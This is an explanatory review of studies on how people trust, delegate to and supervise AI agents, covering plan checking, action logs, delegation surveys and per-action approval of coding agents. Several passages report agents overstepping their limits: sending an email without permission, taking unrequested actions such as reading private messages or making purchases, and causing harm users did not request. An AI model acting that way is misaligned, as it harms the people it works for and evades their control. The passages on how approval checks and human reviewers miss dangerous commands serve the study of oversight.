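| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set weekday alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | Sound | 87% | 98% |
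| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86 per cent of the flawed plans and 87 per cent of the sound ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The share of correct results ranged from 0 to 98 per cent while trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent, which is what Lee and See mean by poor resolution.

The table also shows a problem with the measure. It counted people as miscalibrated if they trusted the credit-card plan, which usually worked, and as calibrated if they trusted the plan for Japan, although the agent nearly always went on to choose the wrong itinerary. Participants were asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, so these scores are partly unfair to them. The currency exchange is a clearer failure, because most people trusted a plan that never worked.

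### What taking part changed

Being involved improved some results and made others worse. The table shows the share of correct results for three of the six tasks and for all six combined.

| People took part in | Currency exchanges | Alarms | Trip to Japan | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0% | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Execution only | 0% | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| Planning only | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |
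| Both stages | 13% | 82% | 22% | 56% |

When people edited the plan, some of the currency exchanges succeeded, which otherwise always failed. But some of the alarm tasks went wrong, even though the original plan had been perfect. Checking each action helped with the trip to Japan because people could correct the agent's choice of itinerary, although more than three-quarters still got a wrong result. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

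Involvement did not improve calibration either. The average score for trust in plans was 0.51 among people who took no part and 0.50 in the other three groups. Three of the six plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all of the agent's original plans would score 0.50. Trust in the final results was better calibrated, at about 0.65, but no better among people who had taken part. People who took part found the work more demanding and felt less confident in the stage they had worked on, but their extra doubt did not help them pick out the errors.

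People's questionnaire answers also did not match their behaviour. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene in execution did so. Yet the groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the agent. Someone reading the logs might have taken the edits and interventions as distrust.

People's general tendency to trust automation correlated with their stated trust in this agent (0.70) much more strongly than their involvement did. Both trust scores came from one questionnaire that people filled in after the tasks, which probably inflates the figure. The same tendency correlated weakly and negatively (−0.17) with calibrated trust in the results. This conflicts with the older experiment, in which "complacent" people caught more failures, so a trusting personality is not a reliable sign of good or bad supervision.

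The exact figures may not apply to today's agents, because current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, the money was imaginary, and people earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. All three flawed plans were also in the tasks that a pilot group had rated riskiest, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a risky task. But better models do not necessarily make checking easier. Lee and See report that people with other work to do, even experienced pilots, tend to miss the failures of highly reliable automation.

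### Why the flawed plans looked right

The plan for the currency exchanges said to log in, buy 10,000 euros, sell 5,000 dollars and confirm both transactions. This covered the whole request, but buying and selling came under the same main step, and the agent could take only one action per main step. It bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In the TV repair task, the plan ended with a sensible step, notifying the user, but the agent had no action for this, so it sent the repair request again.

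A reader comparing either plan with the request would find little wrong, because the mistake lay in how the software would carry out the plan's wording. The tutorial had explained the rule about main steps, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that otherwise seemed fine. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

A person's clear and complete plan is usually good evidence of competence, because people who do not understand a job often leave steps out or put them in the wrong order. A language model, however, can produce a tidy plan whether or not the plan will work. The plan shows only what the agent wrote about its process, though it appears to show the process itself, which Lee and See count as a proper basis for trust.

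He and colleagues suggest displaying each step of an agent's plan with the action the agent expects to take. For the currency exchanges, people would have seen a purchase and no sale. He and colleagues did not test this design, but it is promising because it lets people see the error without knowing how the software works.

### Explanations and action logs

Many agents give users a list of what they did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether this helps people find errors made by Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent's existing log, which records each action and adds summaries and screenshots. Participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual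 aquarium passes. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed it.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list that compared the answer with the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's general approach was reasonable, and this had reassured them about details they needed to check.

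The final design therefore spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another study with 12 people compared it with the original log. People found errors faster with the new design (Hedges' g = −0.65, a difference in standard deviations), but their accuracy was about the same (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. A design that saves time could easily do well in a satisfaction survey even if it also makes people more confident in their mistakes.

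He and colleagues cite a related fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which convincing explanations from a language model led people to over-rely on it when it was wrong. The earlier example shows how an explanation can have this effect without changing a user's overall accuracy. If it persuades the user to accept two more sound plans and two more faulty ones, they accept 78 of the 80 sound plans and 17 of the 20 faulty ones, and are still right 81 times out of 100. But over-reliance has risen from 75 to 85 per cent, and the user will be worse off if accepting a bad plan does more harm than rejecting a good one.

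Explanations do not always have this result. He and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they reduced under-reliance, but the results were not very consistent between settings. An explanation seems most likely to help when it gives people something they can check, such as an assumption about the age at which a child needs a ticket.

### Stated uncertainty and track records

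An agent could instead report its confidence. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), cited by He et al., people saw an AI's predictions with different levels of confidence. The experiment led them to conclude that calibrating people's trust is not enough by itself to improve their decisions.

Suppose Ines's agent says it is 60 per cent sure of a connection, and she would be right 55 per cent of the time by herself. She should still accept its answer, so knowing its confidence doesn't change her decision. The figure is useful only if she can do better than the agent, ask somebody who can, or choose a different flight.

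Some of the older experiments that Lee and See describe gave people something else to look at when the automation was doubtful, and these had better results. In one, the brightness of a display indicated how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources. In another, pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft positions was fallible divided their attention more appropriately between its predictions and the raw data.

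A record of past performance can have a similar effect. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov, 2023) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which telling people the true reliability of a decision-making agent improved both their trust and their performance. Even when the agent's reliability was low, people became better at using its advice only where it fitted. Of these remedies, this is the clearest case of trust and judgement improving together.

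One overall figure is less useful for an agent that does many kinds of work. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing people a separate record for each type of task. Gu sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, into 30 types. A model's score for a type is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons the model won ÷ comparisons it took part in

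The proposed system would show this score to the user and use a second model as a checker for types of task where ties are common. Gu's predictions of the winning model were more accurate when they included the type of task. Gu did not test whether the scores help people delegate.

Win rates could also mislead them. Two equally good models that tie in 60 of 100 comparisons and split the rest would each have a win rate of 20 per cent, which looks poor even if every answer was correct. A model could also win most of its comparisons on a task where both models usually fail. Ines needs to know how often the agent books the right flight, and comparing written answers does not measure that. The general idea of keeping records by task has better support than the use of win rates. Lee and See cite a study of air traffic controllers in which training people on how a decision aid's reliability varied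 with the situation made their trust more appropriate.

### After a mistake

Schwartz and colleagues recommend that agents apologise for errors and offer a way to avoid repeating them, but they do not test either suggestion. They cite an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which a system made errors early and regained people's trust by giving correct answers afterwards. The regained trust was well placed because the system had improved.

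Trust may not fully recover when an unreliable system improves. In earlier research that Lee and See review, people who first used an unreliable system continued to trust and use it less after it became more reliable. One reason may be that people who stop using a system do not see it improve. A designer who releases an agent too early could therefore lose users who would have been happy with the later version.

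An apology alone does not make the next booking more likely to be right. If it restores Ines's trust while the agent's error rate stays the same, it makes her trust less accurate, unless she had overreacted to the mistake. Information about the fault is more useful. Lee and See report that a small, unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and that people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. If the agent explains that it misread a date written in the American order, Ines knows which other bookings to check and can keep using the agent for the rest.

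### Practice and simpler agents

In another experiment that Lee and See describe, participants in a flight simulation managed fuel and steered while an automated system monitored the engines. One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, then handed it back. Afterwards, they were substantially better at noticing when the automation failed. This practice did not depend on persuading anyone to trust the system more or less. However, it requires some of the labour that automation is meant to save, and the benefit may not carry over to an office, which is less orderly than a simulator.

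Designers could also make the agent easier to judge. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may be better than a more capable one that people cannot understand, though they leave open how often this happens. Suppose a complex agent gets 90 per cent of bookings right and Ines catches a quarter of its errors, so that 92.5 per cent end up correct. If a simpler agent gets only 85 per cent right but she catches 60 per cent of its errors, 94 per cent end up correct. A developer who tested the two agents without Ines would choose the complex one, even though the simpler one leads to fewer wrong bookings when she uses it.

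## Do people hand work to agents they do not trust?

A 2026 survey suggests that people will use an agent they doubt if they can check what it does. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 30,903 people who work with software. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9 per cent of them used AI assistants or agents. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports that only 6.6 per cent trusted AI with important decisions. Nearly half said they trusted it when they could verify its work.

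### Models of adoption and delegation

In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people's intention to use a computer system depends on how far they believe it will help them do their work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). That intention leads to use. Later researchers added social influence, such as what a person's boss and colleagues expect, and trust, which matters when a system handles someone's money or data.

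Such models explain intentions fairly well. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues compared eight of them and found that they explained between 17 and 53 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use new software, while a combined model explained about 70 per cent. But people usually report their beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire, which makes the two look more closely related than they are.

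When people's intentions change, their behaviour tends to change less. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006, many of them about health, in which researchers had changed people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If software is similar, a company that strengthens its staff's intention to use an agent should expect their actual use to change by a little over half as much.

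Once Ines has an agent, she also has to decide which jobs to give it. In 2019 Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed that motivation, difficulty, risk and trust affect this decision. Ines might keep the choice of hotel because she enjoys it and hand over the visa forms because she finds them hard. The factors can conflict, since the jobs she finds hardest are often those where she is least able to spot a mistake. Lubars and Tan found that people preferred arrangements in which a person leads and the machine helps. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) reported in *Delegating or Doing?* that, of the four factors, trust had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate.

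### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one random task from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Three of the areas show the range of answers:

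| Area | Average amount (0–4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Trust in AI was lowest for mental health, at 2.49 out of 5. Even there, respondents gave the AI some of the work in more than two-thirds of their answers.

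Trust nevertheless predicted people's preferences better than anything else in the survey. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with a preference for 0.47 more points of automation. People with complete trust therefore wanted about 1.9 points more automation, on a scale of 0 to 4, than people with no trust. The equivalent difference for expected financial savings was only 0.3 points. People who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation, while worries about privacy made no measurable difference.

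The survey does not show that trust matters more than usefulness. Saving money is only one way an agent can be useful, and respondents had to assume that the AI could do the whole task, which removed much of the doubt they would have about a real product's usefulness. Everyone in the survey had used AI before, and 62 per cent viewed it positively, so the results are also weak evidence about people who avoid it.

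Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted the AI to do something how they would like it to do the task. Two-thirds of the usable answers described help or collaboration, and 48 per cent described the AI doing the work itself. About a quarter described both. One person wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for this kind of limited autonomy. However, only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Many people may have taken that right for granted, but the survey cannot distinguish them from people who had not thought about it.

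### What people do when they have the choice

Dizon and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking them about it. They built a website management program in which users could do each task by clicking through pages or asking a chat assistant. Seventy-three undergraduates did 16 tasks, such as writing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the pages, a second could choose freely between the pages and the assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

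Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task both when deleting records and when reading them, even though deleting is riskier. The average was 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them, and the differences between the four kinds of task were not statistically significant. Dizon and colleagues therefore advise designers to build previews and undo functions into the agent rather than rely on users to hold back from risky commands.

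Students had little to lose in this experiment, because the records were not theirs and deleting a user would not have affected anyone. The number of messages is also a rough measure of delegation, because a student who gives one careful instruction and checks the result counts the same as one who gives a careless instruction and does not check the result.

About half of the variation in how much students used the assistant came from differences between students. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a stable tendency to trust machines may explain this, though they did not measure trust. The assistant's limited usefulness could be another reason, because students who were quick with a mouse had little reason to switch. The group told to rely on the assistant made 43 per cent fewer clicks than the group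 without it, but did not finish reliably faster.

The share of variation that lies between people depends on how much the tasks differ, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the survey, in which people's answers depended heavily on the task. Dizon's students did 16 similar office jobs in one program, so they had little reason to treat them differently. If half the tasks had involved messages to their professors, the task would probably have mattered more.

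### Regret about work done well

Pochampally and colleagues gave students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, one of which was emailing a professor. Trust was lowest for this task, and students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good, but all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not done it without permission.

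One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". A user's instruction is therefore not always permission for every step it implies. Students also regretted a smaller action. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file on the computer, although they found the schedule useful.

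The students were much less worried when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, even though the researchers had designed this as the highest-stakes task. The agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. High stakes alone were apparently not enough to make people want control. The email, by contrast, reached another person, and nobody could take it back. To separate these two factors, researchers could have the agent send the same message either to a professor or to the student's own inbox, with or without ten minutes in which to cancel it. Pochampally and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

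Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students thought the agent was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it again. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists studied people's reluctance to rely on software well before language-model agents existed. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants then chose whether to base their pay on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*.

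In 2018 the same researchers found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts reduced it. Participants predicted students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a second experiment, around seven in ten chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two percentiles, compared with just under half of those who could not adjust them.

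A limit of two percentiles also restricts the damage, because no adjustment can make a forecast worse by more than two percentiles. In He and colleagues' experiment, people edited an agent's plans without such a limit and spoiled some alarm tasks that would have worked. For an agent like Ines's, an equivalent limit would let her change the departure by an hour or swap the airline, while the software makes sure the trip still fits the meeting times.

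Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the 2018 experiment in 2023 and mostly confirmed the result, though they had some trouble reproducing it. Letting people choose the type of algorithm also helped, but letting them choose what information it used did not. Control over both the process and the output worked no better than control over just one of them.

Algorithm aversion is less general than the term suggests. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, and others in which they relied on algorithms less for subjective tasks than for objective ones. This fits the earlier meta-analysis of 440 effects, which found a small average aversion but large differences between studies.

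### Distrust and use at work

People in the forecasting experiments chose only once, with money depending on their choice. At work, people can try an agent on a small job, throw away the result and try again later.

The most direct evidence that people use AI they do not trust comes from the annual survey by Stack Overflow (2025), in which 78.5 per cent of respondents used AI tools in their development work. The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI rose from 31 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use AI rose from 76 to 84 per cent (Tech Brew, 2025). If the same people answered both questions in 2025, at least 24.5 per cent of them must have used AI while distrusting its accuracy, because 78.5 and 46 add up to 124.5 per cent.

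Those questions covered AI tools in general. For agents, the best figures come from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026. Use of agents at work had reached 59 per cent, up from 31 per cent in the 2025 survey. But 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves, and 60 per cent blocked them from making system changes without approval. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82 per cent worried about accuracy and 77 per cent about security and data privacy.

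However, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent in 2026, and the share for security fell from 56 to 44 per cent. Use of agents therefore rose as worries about them shrank, whereas use of AI rose as distrust grew. Neither trend shows whether anyone changed their mind, because different people answered each time. The 2026 survey of agents was also separate from the 2025 survey, which had about 49,000 respondents, and was much smaller. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also warns that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual surveys, so the respondents do not represent all developers.

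Gallup, an American polling company, avoids this last problem by drawing random samples of employees. Its *Artificial Intelligence* shows that, in August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including simple chatbots, and do not show whether users trusted it. They are most useful for testing explanations of why people might use AI despite their doubts.

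### Three explanations

*Usefulness may outweigh distrust.* Kemp's (2026) *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing. *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم.. هل تعرف لماذا؟*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, adds that about half of these users spent less time gathering information (52 per cent) or drafting text (47 per cent), while 21 per cent spent more time checking and correcting the AI's output.

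This kind of use requires little trust. Suppose Ines needs an itinerary that would take her 30 minutes to write. Her agent drafts one immediately, she checks it in five minutes, and she writes it herself if the draft is wrong. If p is the probability that the draft is right, using the agent takes her an average of 5 + 30(1 − p) minutes. This is less than 30 minutes as long as p is above one in six, so she should use the agent even if she expects most of its drafts to be wrong.

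If the agent sends the itinerary straight to a client and a mistake takes ten hours to put right, the expected cost is 600(1 − p) minutes, so p has to be above 95 per cent before the agent saves her any time. She needs to trust the same agent far more for the same job because she can no longer catch its mistakes. The calculation for the first case favours the agent, since it assumes that she notices every error, and people in the experiments on plans and action logs often missed them.

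*Employers may decide whether work goes to agents.* Okaz reports that 33 per cent of frequent users felt pressed to use AI to keep up with the pace of work. In organisations that had adopted AI, Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported it were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. But managers may also give more support to teams that already use AI a lot.

Pressure from employers probably does not fully explain why people use agents they do not trust. In Stack Overflow's survey of agents, half of senior executives used them daily, compared with 40 per cent of developers, even though few executives have a boss who makes them use AI. Executives' jobs may, however, contain more tasks that suit it. Pressure can also come from outside the employer. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes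 a software engineer who said that his manager was not pushing him to use AI but that he feared being left behind by the industry.

*People may trust an agent only for some tasks.* This leaves less of a gap to explain, because someone can distrust AI in general but still trust it to rename files. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues supports this. Once they accounted for trust in the agent on the specific task, people's general attitude to AI did not reliably predict how much they wanted to automate. OpenClaw's users also gave the agent different amounts of freedom for different jobs.

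The evidence best supports the view that people hand work to an agent based on both its usefulness and their trust in it for the particular task. They use agents when the work is useful and they can check it, but withhold permission for actions they cannot undo. Trust therefore limits how much autonomy people give an agent more than whether they use one at all. This makes trust a weaker constraint than the 2014 claim might suggest, but a strict one for any product that depends on people letting the agent work unsupervised.

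### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that 47 per cent of weekly AI users named a lack of trust in its results as a barrier to learning with it, compared with 38 per cent of daily users. People who trust AI may use it more often, or frequent use may show them that it works. Daily users may also have jobs in which AI makes fewer mistakes, which would raise both trust and use. People who tried AI, disliked it and stopped would not be counted as users, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody's opinion had changed.

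The delegation survey has the same problem. People who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it, but they may have tried AI because they were already keen on automation. Each person rated nine tasks, so researchers could remove the effect of anything constant about a person, such as age or a trusting nature, by comparing each person's answers only with one another. The published model mixes these comparisons with comparisons between people. Even comparisons within each person alone would not show whether trust in the agent came before the wish to delegate.

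Measuring people's trust in an agent before they first use it, then logging what they do, would at least establish that the trust came before the use. Dizon and colleagues recommend this as the next step after their own study. A link between trust and use could still have other causes, since people who are good with computers may both trust an agent more and find it easier to use.

Random assignment deals with those causes. To test whether use builds trust, a firm could encourage a randomly chosen half of its staff to try an agent. Suppose that after a month 70 per cent of the encouraged group use it every week, compared with 30 per cent of the others, and average trust is 3.4 in the first group and 3.2 in the second. The encouragement raised weekly use by 40 percentage points and average trust by 0.2 points. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives an average gain of 0.5 points among people who used the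 agent because of the encouragement. This is valid only if the encouragement did not raise trust by itself, so an email praising the agent's reliability would bias the result. A free licence or an hour of setup help would be safer.

To test whether trust affects delegation, researchers would need to change users' trust while keeping the agent the same. They could show a random half of users an accurate record of the agent's past performance, then compare how many jobs each half delegates. The record might also make the agent seem more useful, so they would need to measure both trust and perceived usefulness. They could reduce this problem by choosing information that is relevant to trust but not to the quality of the work, such as whether the agent's maker earns commission on the flights it books.

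## Does approving each action keep an agent in check?

People who have doubts about an agent often make it ask before it acts. This protects them only if they notice when a request is dangerous. Long before language models existed, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would notice.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with monitoring work that they do badly. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched for faults. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without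 noticing what they are.

Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. Engineers install it because it can process more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task if the computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough.

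If an agent asks permission before each action, nobody has to watch it constantly. But it may ask hundreds of times a day, nearly always about something harmless, and the rare dangerous request looks much like the others.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* means checking automation too little, usually because it has worked well so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

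When people only had to monitor the automation, they detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was, so the failures were not too hard to see. People missed them when they had other work to do. Developers are usually in that position, because they are thinking about the program when the agent asks for permission.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system when other available information shows that it is wrong. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students usually followed it, even though it contradicted instruments they knew were always right.

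A coding agent can lead its user into both errors. The user may approve a harmful command because the agent proposed it, or assume an action was safe because the agent did not ask for approval.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented.

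To measure how well people supervise an agent, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous. Claude Code's users may have read the requests even though they approved 97 per cent of them. If 20 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.8 per cent, so the users already refuse more than safety might require. The rejected plans do not prove that people are good at finding faults, because a developer may reject a plan simply to try a different approach.

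Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automated check that reviews actions in the user's place blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

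Testers did worse later in their sessions. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Applied to the assumed 20 dangerous commands in 10,000 requests, these rates give the following results:

| Reviewer | Share stopped | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, average | 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
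| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Testers, after 50 requests | 5% | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| Automated check | 89% | 17.8 | 2.2 |

If users also refused 3 per cent of all requests, as Claude Code's users do, they would refuse 300, of which fewer than three would be dangerous. A manager who saw 300 refusals in the log might think the team was supervising its agent closely.

Adding a person to the automated check would not have helped much either. The check let 116 of the planted commands through, and testers had stopped only six of those. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the planted commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone.

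Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so a deleted database would not have hurt them and they had little reason to fear blame. Developers might be more careful with their own projects and do better, but the testers knew that somebody was watching, so developers working unobserved could also do worse.

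Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people rather than the same people as they tire. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. The study also cannot show whether people pay more attention after they catch something dangerous.

Real sessions give the result some support. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, developers chose which method to use, and some may approve actions by hand because their systems are easier to damage.

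The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have passed the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

### What the request tells people

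Some permission requests are hard for even a careful reader to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave users too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

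Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval requests written in plain language. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the agent had been asked to do, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every request described the action and any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

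| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An automated check decides when to ask | 10.0 | 54% |
| People set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

People who approved every action blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6 per cent for the testers in Anthropic's study. Plain descriptions probably helped, as did the short task and the large share of requests that deserved a refusal. People may also have approved some actions because they liked them. In this group, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which does not show that they were inattentive. The two rates therefore do not measure quite the same ability, but the gap suggests that 13.6 per cent is not a fixed limit on human attention.

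Reducing the requests from 18 to 10 did not help people catch more. This doesn't rule out fatigue as a problem for developers, because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much.

The standing rules did worst, mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. For each kind of action, participants could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never act, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they usually agreed. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, participants felt highly in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they had stopped.

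### Checking the code but not the actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code often approve some of its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant.

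Reviewing the code afterwards cannot reveal everything the agent did. An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the finished program. Only 20 per cent of the developers kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how much they approve.

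Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without scrutiny. These developers may be more careful in general, or the comparison may give them something specific to check. These findings all come from survey answers, so they show how developers describe their habits, not how many dangerous actions they miss.

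### More freedom and more interruptions

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent work without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

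Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this account. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky command.

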